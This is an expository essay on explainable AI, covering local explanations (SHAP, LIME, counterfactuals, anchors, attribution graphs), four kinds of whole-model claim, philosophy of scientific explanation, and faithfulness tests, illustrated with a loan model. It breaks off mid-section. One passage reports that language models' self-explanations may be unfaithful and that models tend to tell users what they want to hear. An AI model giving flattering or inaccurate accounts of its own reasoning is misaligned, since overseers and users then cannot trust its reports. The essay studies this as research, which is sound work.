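# When explanations of individual AI decisions add up to understanding the whole model

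## Explanations of single decisions and claims about a whole model

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of machine-learned models understandable to people. Some of its methods produce local explanations, which are accounts of why a model gave a particular output for a particular input. Others aim at whole-model claims, which describe how a model behaves or works across a stated range of inputs and are often called "global explanations" in the literature. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021), which reviews more than 50 surveys of the field, makes the same division. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) illustrates it with two questions about lending, namely why a particular person's application failed and what information is crucial for getting a loan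 at all. A rejected applicant asks the first question, but a risk officer deciding whether the bank should use the model needs an answer to the second and often has only tools built to explain single decisions.

A model is a function from inputs to outputs. A loan model, for example, takes the figures on an application and returns "approve" or "reject", or an estimated chance of default. Training sets this function by adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large set of past examples. Anyone with access can read the parameters or run the model on any application. But a single prediction by a neural network can take millions of multiplications, far more than a person can follow. Nobody can try every input either, since an application with just thirty yes-or-no questions can be filled in more than a billion ways.

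Claims about a model therefore usually depend on the input distribution, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in the setting that the claim is about. A lender to students and a lender to farmers could use the same model and see quite different error rates, because different people apply. "The model rarely rejects people with steady jobs" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the group of applicants. The data that developers hold back for testing only approximate the real distribution, sometimes badly.

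### Kinds of local explanation

The most common kind of explanation for a single decision is feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed the version known as SHAP. In principle, SHAP reveals a rejected applicant's details to the model one at a time, fills the gaps with values from other, randomly drawn applicants, and measures how much the score changes at each step. The change from revealing a feature depends on which others have already been revealed, so the feature's SHAP value is the average change over all possible orders.

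LIME, the other widely used method, explains a decision by fitting a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the complex one. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the complex model on each, and fits the surrogate to the results, with copies closest to the original counting most (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). The surrogate is typically a weighted sum of a handful of features, and its weights are the explanation. The surrogate only has to match the complex model near that one input, and may be badly wrong elsewhere.

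A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have led to a different output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the loan would have been approved at £45,000, with everything else the same. This explanation doesn't require describing the model's internal logic, and anyone who can run the model can check it by entering the new income. That is an advantage over attributions such as SHAP and LIME, which Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* describes as a kind of model on top of the model, while a counterfactual reflects the model's raw predictions. But counterfactuals are narrow, since several can be true of the same rejection (a smaller debt might also have worked) and none implies that everyone earning £45,000 gets a loan.

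Readers do overgeneralize local explanations in this way. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the example of a model that judges the sentiment of short texts. In a sentence containing "not bad", LIME correctly gives "not" a positive influence, but a reader who assumes the same for "not good" will misjudge the model's behavior. The paper instead proposes explaining a prediction with an anchor, a condition that the input meets and that, with high probability, keeps the model's output the same however the rest of the input varies. For a model of loan repayment, one anchor was a FICO score (a common American credit score) of 649 or less, which led to the prediction "bad loan". The required probability was 95%, measured on artificial applications that met the condition and took their other values from real data. An anchor therefore specifies which inputs it applies to, though the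 paper warns that its anchors describe the model's behavior on only part of the input space.

A circuit is a subset of a neural network's components and connections that is said to carry out a given task. An attribution graph is narrower. It shows how a language model's internal features influenced one another and the output on one prompt. A feature here is a pattern of internal activity, often one that matches a recognisable concept. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which was developed at the AI company Anthropic. For a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), researchers asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The graph ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from these, together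 with features for "capital", to the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the Texas step was real on this prompt. They call such cases existence proofs and do not claim that the same mechanism operates elsewhere. Their caution seems right, given that *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) found no single circuit even for one simple, much-studied language task.

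Language models can also generate explanations of their own decisions. A model asked why it advised against a loan will write something sensible about debt and income. But this explanation is another output of the same model, and nothing guarantees its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computes, regardless of how plausible it sounds. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) lists several reasons for doubt, including that models tend to give answers that users want to hear and that asking for reasons may change the decision. The background section of *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Madsen and colleagues that found low faithfulness across models.

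More recent measurements are more favorable. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), seeing a model's stated reasons helped other models predict what it would do. For the best models, these reasons corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit an input to reverse their own answer. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, however, the benefit of size faded beyond fairly modest models. Stated reasons are informative, but an auditor who took them at face value would still make many mistakes.

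### Four kinds of whole-model claim

People can mean different things when they say they understand a model, and each claim needs different evidence. A bank might make any of the following claims about its loan model.

"It does not use postcode" is a reliance claim, meaning a claim about whether the model depends on a given input feature. Read strictly, it means that changing only the postcode would not change the output for any possible application. A looser reading allows for rare or tiny changes under the bank's own input distribution. Even when the strict claim is true, the model can still get much the same information from another field, such as the local branch that took the application, and the bank may care about that.

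A rule claim describes how a model treats a certain kind of input and how often it makes exceptions, as in "It rejects applicants with a credit score below 650, with at most five exceptions in a hundred." The input distribution is also part of the claim, because the exceptions may be concentrated among people who rarely apply to one bank but often apply to another. An anchor has the same form as a rule claim, but its 95% refers to artificial applications that the method generated, which may not resemble the applications a bank receives.

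A mechanism claim is about the internal procedure the model uses to do a task. An example is the claim that the model works out what share of income the repayments would take and compares that share with a limit. Inputs and outputs alone cannot show whether such a claim is true, because one model could calculate the share while another looked up its answer in an enormous stored table, and the two could agree on every application ever made. The difference would still matter to an engineer who wanted to repair one of them.

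The last kind is the absence claim, that the model never, or almost never, does a certain thing: "It never approves a loan whose yearly repayments exceed the applicant's yearly income." The claim about postcode is also negative, but it concerns what the output depends on rather than what the model does. Absence claims are hard to support with examples because the cases that would refute them are rare almost by definition, and a thousand ordinary approvals provide little evidence about the unusual application on which the model might fail.

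### The comparison with accuracy testing

Testers measure a model's accuracy on many examples, but Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) point out in *EXSUM* that claims about a model's reasoning are routinely based on little more than one. Their example is a neural network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. It labels one positive review correctly, but a random guess would do so half the time, so a tester runs the whole test set and reports that the model is right on 97.6% of positive reviews. In the explanation of that same review, "memorable" has a SHAP value of 0.48, on a scale where the largest value in the test set is 1, and "for" has −0.02. These values from one review are not enough to show that the model generally relies on strongly positive words and ignores filler.

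Zhou and colleagues turned this impression into rules and counted how often each held. Words more positive than "memorable" had a SHAP value of 0.48 or above only 3.1% of the time. Filler words stayed within 0.05 of zero in 64% of cases, so more than a third had an influence that was missing from the impression. The first rule is strict because it uses a high value from one sentence as the minimum for every other. With the minimum lowered to −0.01, the rule holds about 90% of the time, but around 71% of all words would also meet it, whatever their meaning, so a reader learns very little from it about positive words in particular.

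Accuracy is easier to count because the model gets each test case right or wrong. A local explanation is a list of numbers, a sentence or a diagram, so somebody has to decide beforehand what in it would count against the general claim. People mostly skip this step. Zhou and colleagues give an example from lending. If gender weighs heavily in the decision about one applicant, there is reason to suspect discrimination, and a small weight is mildly reassuring, but a claim about the model's fairness needs evidence from a population of applicants.

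A single explanation can still be very useful for suggesting what to investigate. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of one post showed that the model relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The researchers then found that "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples and that 99% of those were about atheism, which gave them a reason to expect the same fault on other posts. This count describes the training data and doesn't show how often the word determines the model's answers, but few people would have used the classifier after seeing both the explanation and the count.

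### From cases to the whole, and back

Much of the literature moves freely between explaining single decisions and explaining a whole model. *Scope of Interpretability*, a chapter in an older edition of Molnar's textbook, says that explanations of single predictions can be "listed or aggregated" for a group. In *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021) go further, building up from individual explanations to clusters and eventually to the whole model. They call the reverse straightforward, because anyone who can interpret a model globally can explain a single prediction.

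Both steps can fail even when every explanation is accurate. Suppose a loan model ignores where people live, except that it rejects everyone from one district, home to 1% of applicants. For the other 99%, the SHAP value of the postcode will be close to zero. Fifty explanations picked at random will more likely than not include nobody from the district. All fifty can be accurate even though the claim that the model does not use postcode is false.

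Conversely, a true account of the whole model may not explain a single decision. Ribeiro and colleagues note that an explanation faithful to the model everywhere would also be faithful near any single input, so Carrillo and colleagues are right about explanations of that kind. But the global methods in *Methods Overview* describe a model's average behaviour across a dataset. In the example, a correct average would show that postcode has almost no effect, even though postcode is the entire reason for rejecting an applicant from the district with a good income and no debts.

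## Deciding what kind of understanding the claim needs

In the loan model example, fifty accurate explanations did not reveal an exception. A longer list would have included it, but even a list of every case may not explain why the cases form a pattern. Philosophers of science have argued since 1948 about what else an explanation of a pattern needs. Although they mostly had physics in mind, each of their answers suggests a test for claims about a whole model.

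### The problem in note 33

In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and the particular circumstances. For example, we can explain why a stone took three seconds to land by deducing the time from Galileo's law of free fall and the height from which someone dropped the stone. It seems natural to explain laws in the same way, by deducing them from more general ones, and physicists derive a close approximation of Galileo's law from Newton's laws.

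Galileo's law also follows from the statement "Galileo's law is true, and so is the Boyle-Charles law of gases", since any statement of the form "A and B" implies A. But nobody would accept this as an explanation of why stones fall as they do. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) use this example in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*. Hempel and Oppenheim knew of the problem. In a footnote usually cited as note 33, they wrote that explaining laws presents "peculiar problems for which we can offer no solution at present", and they limited their theory to individual events. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, thinks the situation is no better now.

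An auditor who joins fifty local explanations with "and" has the same problem. The list implies each of its members but doesn't explain why debt mattered in all of them. Hempel later wrote, in a passage that Páez quotes, that laws are not "conveniently telescoped summaries of finite sets of data". This suggests that a whole-model claim must, at minimum, imply something about applications outside the list that prompted it. "The model rejects anyone whose repayments exceed 40% of income" does this, so an auditor can look for exceptions, whereas "Debt decided these fifty rejections" covers only the listed cases.

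The longest list of all is the model's complete parameters. Páez discusses an argument by Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher that such a list explains a neural network's output, because the output follows deductively from the parameters and the input, and a deduction remains a deduction however long it gets. Páez replies that a description of the parameters is only a conjunction of particular facts, with nothing general in it. That goes too far, because the parameters fix the output for every possible input, and earlier in the same chapter Páez compares a model to a law of nature for much this reason. Páez also argues that nobody can verify the values inside the network, but a developer can read them.

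The physics of gases offers a better objection to the complete list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Explanation* points out that even a perfect record of the paths of 6 × 10²³ molecules in a container would omit an important fact about the final pressure, which is that almost any other starting arrangement with the same volume, temperature and pressure would have led to the same result. A record of every multiplication behind one rejected loan likewise would not show that the model would also have rejected the applicant with a different job and half the debt.

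Note 33 is about why a law holds, but an overseer often needs to know only that it holds. If the claim concerns the 400 applications that a bank decided in March, and somebody has correctly checked all 400, no further evidence is possible. The problem doesn't affect reliance claims or rule claims unless somebody also claims to know the reason behind them. It matters much more for mechanism claims, which are supposed to give that reason.

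### Fewer facts to accept separately

Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, argues that scientific understanding is "global rather than local", meaning that it lies in the whole stock of accepted laws. For example, physicists can derive from the mechanics of molecules that gases obey the Boyle-Charles law, diffuse at the rates given by Graham's law, and have particular heat capacities. If they could derive only one of these facts, Friedman argues, they would have exchanged one brute fact for another. But the same mechanics explains all three, along with the motions of planets and falling bodies, so physicists now have one thing to accept instead of several. The fundamental laws can provide this understanding even if they are as strange as quantum mechanics.

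The difficulty is in the counting, because anyone can turn four laws into one by writing "and" between them. Friedman therefore counts only statements that people can accept independently, meaning roughly that there are sufficient grounds for accepting one that are not also sufficient grounds for accepting the other. The size of a set of laws is the smallest number of such statements, none of them divisible any further, that together say the same as the set. Write con(S) for the independently acceptable consequences of a law S. Then S explains those consequences if adding it makes the set smaller:

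size(con(S) together with S) < size(con(S))

Newton's laws meet Friedman's definition, but the conjunction of Boyle's law and Graham's law does not, because it still leaves two statements to accept. Friedman then loosens the definition slightly so that adding an irrelevant law to a good explanation does not disqualify it.

A summary of many explanations should reduce the number of separate facts about the model that its reader has to accept. Suppose an auditor learns from three batches of explanations that a loan model rejects students with large card debts, farmers with heavy equipment loans, and pensioners with new mortgages. The auditor later finds that the model rejects anyone whose repayments exceed 40% of income. If everyone in those three groups is over that limit, this one rule replaces the three separate facts. Labeling the groups "high-risk profiles" would not replace them, because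 the reader would still have to accept that the model rejects each group.

The original number of findings is less clear than it looks. If some of the students live abroad, the students could count as one finding or two. Friedman admits he has nothing "very illuminating" to say about what makes two statements independently acceptable. *Explanation = Unification* (2022) defends his theory against one of its early critics but still finds serious objections to how he uses independent acceptability.

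That early critic was Philip Kitcher, who also emphasized unification but counted patterns of argument instead of laws, as Friedman had. A pattern is a template with blanks, such as "Organisms with two copies of gene A develop trait P", and instructions for filling them. The best explanations belong to the system that derives the most conclusions from the fewest and strictest patterns. One advantage of this standard is that it excludes irrelevant conditions. In an example that Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), takes from earlier writers, a magician casts a spell on some table salt. All salt under the spell dissolves in water, but the spell has nothing to do with it. A system that already covers ordinary salt gains nothing from an added pattern for enchanted salt. Likewise, "it rejects people with a score below 650 who apply by telephone" may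 be true of a model that rejects everybody below 650, but the shorter rule is better.

But a description can be economical without explaining anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry gives the example of intelligence tests. If ten tests all correlate with a single common factor, those ten correlations are enough to derive the 45 correlations between pairs of tests, but they don't show what causes good performance. A statistical summary of ten thousand feature attributions could be just as compact and reveal as little about how the model works. Kitcher's view also has trouble with degrees of explanation. He dismisses the spell because a more unified account is available, but by that standard Galileo's law would explain nothing once Newton's laws were known, when it surely still explains something.

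Neural networks may also lack a unified way of working, since nothing in their training guarantees that they will rely on a small number of principles. The 2026 finding that even one simple language task had no single circuit is a reason to take this possibility seriously. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply a list of explanatory virtues from the philosophy of science to research on the internals of neural networks, and they recommend looking for explanations that unify. This is reasonable advice for choosing between accounts that fit the network equally well, but it gives no reason to believe a tidy account that nobody has tested.

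### The range of an explanation

Woodward (1997) argues in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* that an explanation lets us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. For example, the electric field around a long charged wire has strength E = λ/(2πε₀r), where λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. The formula gives the field at one point, but it also implies that doubling the charge would double the field and doubling the distance would halve it. It correctly leaves out whether the wire is copper or iron, because that makes no difference to the field.

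The changes that matter are interventions, which alter a quantity from outside and affect the outcome only through that quantity. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but moving the needle by hand won't cause one, so the barometer does not explain the storm. A generalization is invariant if it still holds when someone intervenes on the conditions it mentions. Woodward's example of one that is not invariant is "All the coins in my pocket are dimes". It stays true when the weather changes, but becomes false when someone puts a penny in the pocket.

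Software models are unusually convenient subjects for this approach. An auditor can change one entry on a loan application, leave everything else as it was, and run the model again. Comparing rich applicants with poor ones is a much weaker method, because they also differ in their jobs, debts and addresses. Suppose the bank approved every holder of a gold card last year. If adding a gold card to a rejected application changes nothing, the pattern is like the coins. (The edit is informative about the model only. A person who really earned more might also save more, and so submit a different application altogether.)

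Hitchcock and Woodward measure an explanation's depth by the range of these changes. Their example is a formula that predicts a plant's height from the water and fertilizer it receives. The formula explains a little, but it fails if the gardener gives the plant the whole season's water on the last day. A theory of the plant's physiology would hold up under many more changes. They also have an answer to note 33. Newton's laws include the mass and radius of the Earth, so they show what Galileo's law depends on and how it would differ on Mars, whereas Galileo's law joined to a law of gases contains no such quantity.

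A claim about a model should therefore name the quantities that somebody may change and the range over which it holds, and it should hold everywhere in that range. Hitchcock and Woodward describe a doctored version of Galileo's law that is right for a few selected heights and wrong for those in between. They require a relationship to hold throughout some range around the actual values. The earlier counterfactual explanation, that the model would have approved the loan at an income of £45,000, correctly answers one what-if question. It leaves open what happens at £44,000 and, if the model can reject a higher income after approving a lower one, at £46,000.

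Range in this sense differs from what philosophers call scope, which is the number of cases a claim covers. Hitchcock and Woodward imagine two circuits of nerve cells, one found in animals as different as snails and humans, the other in a single species of snail. The description of the more widespread circuit has greater scope, but both descriptions may hold under exactly the same interventions, in which case neither is deeper.

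That may be right for biology, but an overseer can't ignore scope. Suppose a higher income always improves an applicant's chances between £20,000 and £60,000, whatever the other entries are. The claim has a wide range, but it is of little use to a bank where most customers earn less than £20,000. Interventions alone also can't supply the rate of exceptions in a rule claim, because that rate depends on who applies. Depth can also conflict with accuracy. Hitchcock and Woodward note that rough formulas fitted to data are often more accurate in their own narrow domain than the field's deeper theories. An account that helps an engineer repair the model may therefore predict next month's approvals less well than a crude rule.

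### Single cases and general causes

Even conclusive evidence that a factor caused one decision doesn't show that it typically has that effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives an example, which goes back to Deborah Rosen, of a golf ball that hits a tree and rebounds into the hole. Hitting the tree caused the hole-in-one, although hitting trees doesn't generally cause holes-in-one. The entry uses this example against the view that every single causal fact is an instance of a general one. The same can happen with loans if a pay rise takes an applicant just over the limit for a subsidized scheme, and the model then applies stricter rules and rejects the application. An auditor can confirm that the higher income caused this rejection by lowering the figure and running the model again, but it is still false that higher income generally causes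 rejections.

A general causal claim can also be true when it has no instances. Drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, although nobody has ever done it. The philosopher Ellery Eells took this to show that general causal claims cannot be summaries of single cases. Similarly, a loan model might approve any application that lists an income in the billions, but until such an application arrives, there is no decision to explain. This makes absence claims even harder to support with examples.

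Some philosophers, including David Lewis and Daniel Hausman, regard general causal claims as generalizations about single cases. This view gives the most support to adding explanations up, but less than one might expect, because, as the same entry points out, such generalizations needn't hold in most cases. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is true, though most mosquitoes don't carry it. "Large debts cause rejections" could be true in the same loose way of a model in which debt makes no difference for nine applicants in ten.

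One proposal for making general causes precise, from Nancy Cartwright, is in terms of probability. A factor C causes an effect E if

P(E | C and B) > P(E | not-C and B)

for every background context B, where a context is a particular combination of the other causes of E that C does not itself bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* explains why the contexts have to be separate. Smokers could have less lung cancer than non-smokers overall if most of them lived in the country and city air were more dangerous than smoking, even though smoking raised the risk in both places.

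The following invented figures for two branches of a bank have the same structure.

| Branch | Applicants with a guarantor | Approved | Applicants without a guarantor | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 100 | 90% | 900 | 80% |
| Rural | 900 | 40% | 100 | 30% |
| Both | 1,000 | 45% | 1,000 | 75% |

Applicants with a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the borrower does not) have an approval rate 10 points higher than those without one at each branch, but 30 points lower overall. A reader who saw only the overall figure would think that the model penalizes guarantors. Eells used the term "mixed cause" for a factor that raises the probability of an effect in some contexts but not in others, and held that general causal claims are always relative to a population. So before calling a feature a cause of approvals in general, an auditor should check whether its effect has the same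 direction in each relevant group.

However, insisting on every context is too strict for most purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique* describes John Dupré's objection, which imagines a very rare gene that makes smoking protect its carriers from lung cancer. By Cartwright's definition, smoking would then no longer cause lung cancer, which hardly anyone would accept. Dupré seems right about rule claims, since the rare group can go into the stated exceptions, but that group may be the one that matters most for an absence claim.

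Effects can also cancel. Birth control pills promote thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself promotes thrombosis. If the two effects are the same size, the pills make no difference overall. *The Metaphysics of Causation* distinguishes this net effect from the component effects along each path. Inside a network, postcode could push a score up by one path and down by another, so that the output never changes. The reliance claim "it does not use postcode" would then be true, because it is about the output. But parts of the network would still respond to postcode, and if an engineer removed one of the two paths, the score would start to depend on it.

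### Understanding a decision and understanding the model

Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), doubts the assumption made so far that a person can at least understand single decisions before knowing much about the model. Philosophers distinguish understanding why something happened from understanding a whole system, which means grasping how its parts depend on one another. In Páez's example, someone who has often heard on television that greenhouse gases are warming the Earth knows why it is warming, but can't say what would happen if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa in 1883. Answering such questions takes some knowledge of the atmosphere as a whole. Páez concludes, following the philosopher Stephen Grimm, that understanding why is a local form of understanding a system, and that understanding a model's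 decision requires some understanding of the model.

If that is correct, nobody can fully understand individual decisions first and then build up to the model. The two kinds of understanding have to develop together, because fully understanding a decision requires understanding part of the model. This also suggests a simple check for anyone who bases a general claim on a set of local explanations, which is to ask them what the model would have done in one of those cases if two or three entries had been different. Someone who can only repeat the attribution scores has information about the decision but not much understanding of it.

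Páez also argues that changing inputs and watching the outputs is not genuine reasoning about what would have happened. He says it produces generalizations with "a very weak inductive base", and that real answers must come from theory. That is a fair description of someone who tries five changes and guesses the rest. It is hard to accept as a general rule, because scientists use controlled changes to find out what depends on what, and Woodward's account treats such changes as the pattern for explanation. The applicant who enters £45,000 and gets a yes knows the result of that change without any theory. Theory is needed for changes nobody has tried, and these make up nearly all the changes that a claim about the whole model covers.

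In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez takes a more practical view and ties understanding a system to success in using it. This at least makes understanding observable to others. But success depends on the cases the system is used on. A loan officer may work well with a model for years if nobody submits the kind of application on which it fails.

### Simplifications that help and simplifications that mislead

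Any account of a large model that a person can follow will leave things out, and some of what it contains will be false. The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that these omissions and falsehoods need not prevent understanding. Science is full of simplified models, which she calls "felicitous falsehoods", that help people grasp facts they otherwise could not. Páez applies the idea to AI and compares such models to an underground railway map, which distorts the distances between stations but must have the right lines, stations and interchanges. A representation can be what Elgin calls "true enough" by being approximately true, wrong only in irrelevant respects, or wrong only about cases its users do not care about. Will Fleisher defends AI explanation tools on similar grounds in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). He argues that a surrogate that works quite differently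 from the original model can still provide real understanding of it, as idealized models do in science.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is much less forgiving of such explanations. In a passage Páez quotes, she argues that they must be wrong, because one that matched the original model completely would equal it, and nobody would then need the original. There is a small exception when a large network turns out to compute something simple, because a short rule could then match it exactly. But the bank might as well use that rule instead, so Rudin's practical point stands.

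Whether an error is harmless depends on the claim. A surrogate that ignores postcode might match the loan model for every applicant except the 1% who live in the one district where postcode affects the decision. The surrogate is accurate enough to forecast how many loans the bank will make next year, but it can't support a claim about fair treatment, because that claim is about the 1%.

A surrogate can also predict perfectly and give the wrong reason. If everyone in the district applies through one local branch, and nobody else uses it, a surrogate that relies on the branch will reject the same people as a model that relies on the postcode. Páez discusses a similar example from Duncan Pritchard, in which someone who blames vandals for a house fire caused by faulty wiring does not understand why the house burned down. Páez answers with an engineer who investigates a collapsed bridge using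 Newton's physics, which is strictly false, though this hardly seems to spoil the explanation. Newton's errors are far too small to matter to a bridge, whereas blaming vandals gets the cause of the fire wrong. The surrogate also gets the cause wrong, so if the bank closed the branch in response, the model would still reject the same people when they applied elsewhere.

Anyone who offers a simplified account should therefore say which parts are meant literally, as the stations on the map are, and where the account stops working. Páez quotes a warning from Mittelstadt and colleagues that a local approximation is "at worst misleading" if the recipient does not understand its limits. Whoever offers the account then needs to test the literal parts by intervention, because good predictions would not have exposed the mistake about the branch.

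### Algorithm, code and run

A correct explanation can still describe the wrong thing. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three things a person might know about a computer program: the algorithm it follows, how the code carries out that algorithm, and what happened when a particular machine ran the code on particular data. Full transparency is often impossible, and Creel recommends seeking whichever form is most useful for the task.

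Suppose two banks use a loan model with the same algorithm and code, but one bank's import software records income in thousands, so that £30,000 arrives as 30. An auditor who studied only the algorithm and code, or who computed explanations on a clean copy of the data, would miss the error because it occurs only in the actual runs. But even a thousand flawless records of runs would not describe the algorithm, for the same reasons that no other list of cases would.

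Creel's scheme fits trained networks a little awkwardly. A network's code is short, mostly multiplication and addition, and its developers know the training procedure well. But they have no description of the procedure the network has learned, which is spread across its parameters and which no programmer wrote. That procedure may not reduce to a compact algorithm. The scheme still helps in deciding what evidence a claim needs. A mechanism claim is about the learned procedure, whereas a claim that the bank never approves loans above a certain size also covers the import software and anything else that can alter the input or output when the system runs.

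## Checking single explanations before combining them

An auditor who wants to support a claim about the whole loan model might collect a few hundred local explanations. Combining them is pointless if they are wrong. Even an explanation that reflects the model perfectly can reveal almost nothing about how the model treats other applicants, and an informative one can be impossible for anybody outside the bank to check.

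### Removing and changing inputs

The most common way to test faithfulness is to remove the features an explanation ranks highest and see how much the output changes. In the deletion test for images, a tester blanks out the highest-ranked pixels step by step and records how fast the model's score for its original answer falls. The insertion test starts with a blank image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. Researchers often combine the two results into one number. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), for example, subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve.

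Other tests start from a set of features that an explanation gives as the reasons. Sufficiency is the drop in the score after removing all other features, so a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop after removing the features in the set, so a large drop is good. Infidelity, which applies to attributions, is the average squared error when the tester uses them to predict how random changes to the input will change the score. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of these three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

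Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can give opposite results for the same explanation. Suppose the loan model rejects anyone with large debts and also anyone with a low credit score, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the debts scores perfectly on sufficiency, because the debts alone would lead to rejection. But it fails completely on comprehensiveness, because without the debts the model would still reject the applicant for the low credit score.

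Shanklin and colleagues argue that testers must justify their choice of test by how the explanation will be used. They discuss the notice that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, listing the principal reasons. Sufficiency is the natural test for a claim about a rule, such as "the model rejects anyone with large debts". Comprehensiveness comes closer to testing a claim about which features the model relies on, but the tester should remove features together as well as one at a time. In the example, removing the debts alone changes nothing, although the model uses them.

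Every test of this kind also has to replace what it removes with something. For example, a loan application with the debt set to zero describes a person with no debt, not a person whose debt is unknown. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods for a standard image classifier, replacing pixels with zeros, averages, random noise or shuffled patches. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement.

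They prove the same thing happens for a model that is only a weighted sum. Take the score 5a + 2b and an input with a = 1 and b = 4. Setting a to zero lowers the score by 5 and setting b to zero lowers it by 8, so b looks more important. But if noise of the same size is added to each, the noise in a changes the score more, so a looks more important. Both results are correct, because setting a value to zero measures how much it contributes to this score, while adding noise measures how sensitive the score is to changes in it.

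None of the common replacements that Picard and colleagues tried both removed the information and kept the images natural. This matters because a network's score may fall simply because the altered image looks unnatural. Insertion gave steadier rankings than deletion, but 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything in the training data, so the steadiness is not very reassuring. One response is a test called ROAD, which fills the gaps with noisy estimates of the missing values. *Smaller is Better* (2025) prefers it to an older test, ROAR, which requires computationally heavy retraining after each removal. Retraining also produces a different model from the one the auditor wants to understand. For loan applications, a sensible precaution is to try several replacements taken from real applicants and trust only the results that hold for all of them.

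### Randomizing the model

Another kind of test replaces a network's parameters with random numbers. If an explanation depends on what the network has learned, it should change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this to test saliency maps, which are feature attributions shown as pictures with the important pixels highlighted. They randomized image classifiers layer by layer, from the output down. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which had nothing to do with the images, until each network had memorized more than 95% of the labels.

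Maps based on the plain gradient, meaning how fast the score changes with each pixel, changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative values while tracing the score back to the pixels, gave almost the same map for a network with random parameters as for the trained one. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using any trained model. An outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the answer "bird", so people who judged the maps by eye were easily misled.

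Failing this test is not conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. On images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation did as well on the test as the plain gradient. Passing is also weak evidence, because a method that scrambled the parameters into meaningless scores would pass, since its scores would change whenever the parameters did.

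Explanation methods can also be biased. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested attribution methods on language models that should not have learned to associate any particular word or position with an answer, and the methods still favored some words and positions over others. This is worse than random error for an auditor who plans to combine explanations, because a bias they all share won't average out. If the opening words of a thousand letters all receive high scores, the pattern may come from the method rather than the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish, recommends testing findings against explicit alternatives. An easy first test is to run the whole procedure, including the step that combines the explanations, on a randomized model and check whether the pattern remains.

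### Attributions that answer another question

A SHAP value can be calculated correctly and still mislead an auditor about a particular applicant. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) shows this for models that apply different formulas to different inputs. Suppose a loan model scores homeowners on income and debt, and renters on savings and time in their job. Savings don't affect a homeowner's score, but SHAP can still give them credit. In half of the orders in which SHAP reveals the features, savings come before home ownership, when the calculation still allows for the applicant being a renter. If 20% of applicants rent, and the features are independent, a homeowner's savings get a tenth (½ × 20%) of the credit they would get under the renters' formula. This credit is useful evidence that the model uses savings for some applicants, but it could lead an auditor to think that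 savings affected the homeowner's score.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result about SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients adds up the effects of small changes along a path from a reference input to the real one. Both methods are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the model's score minus an average or reference score. Both are also linear, meaning that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

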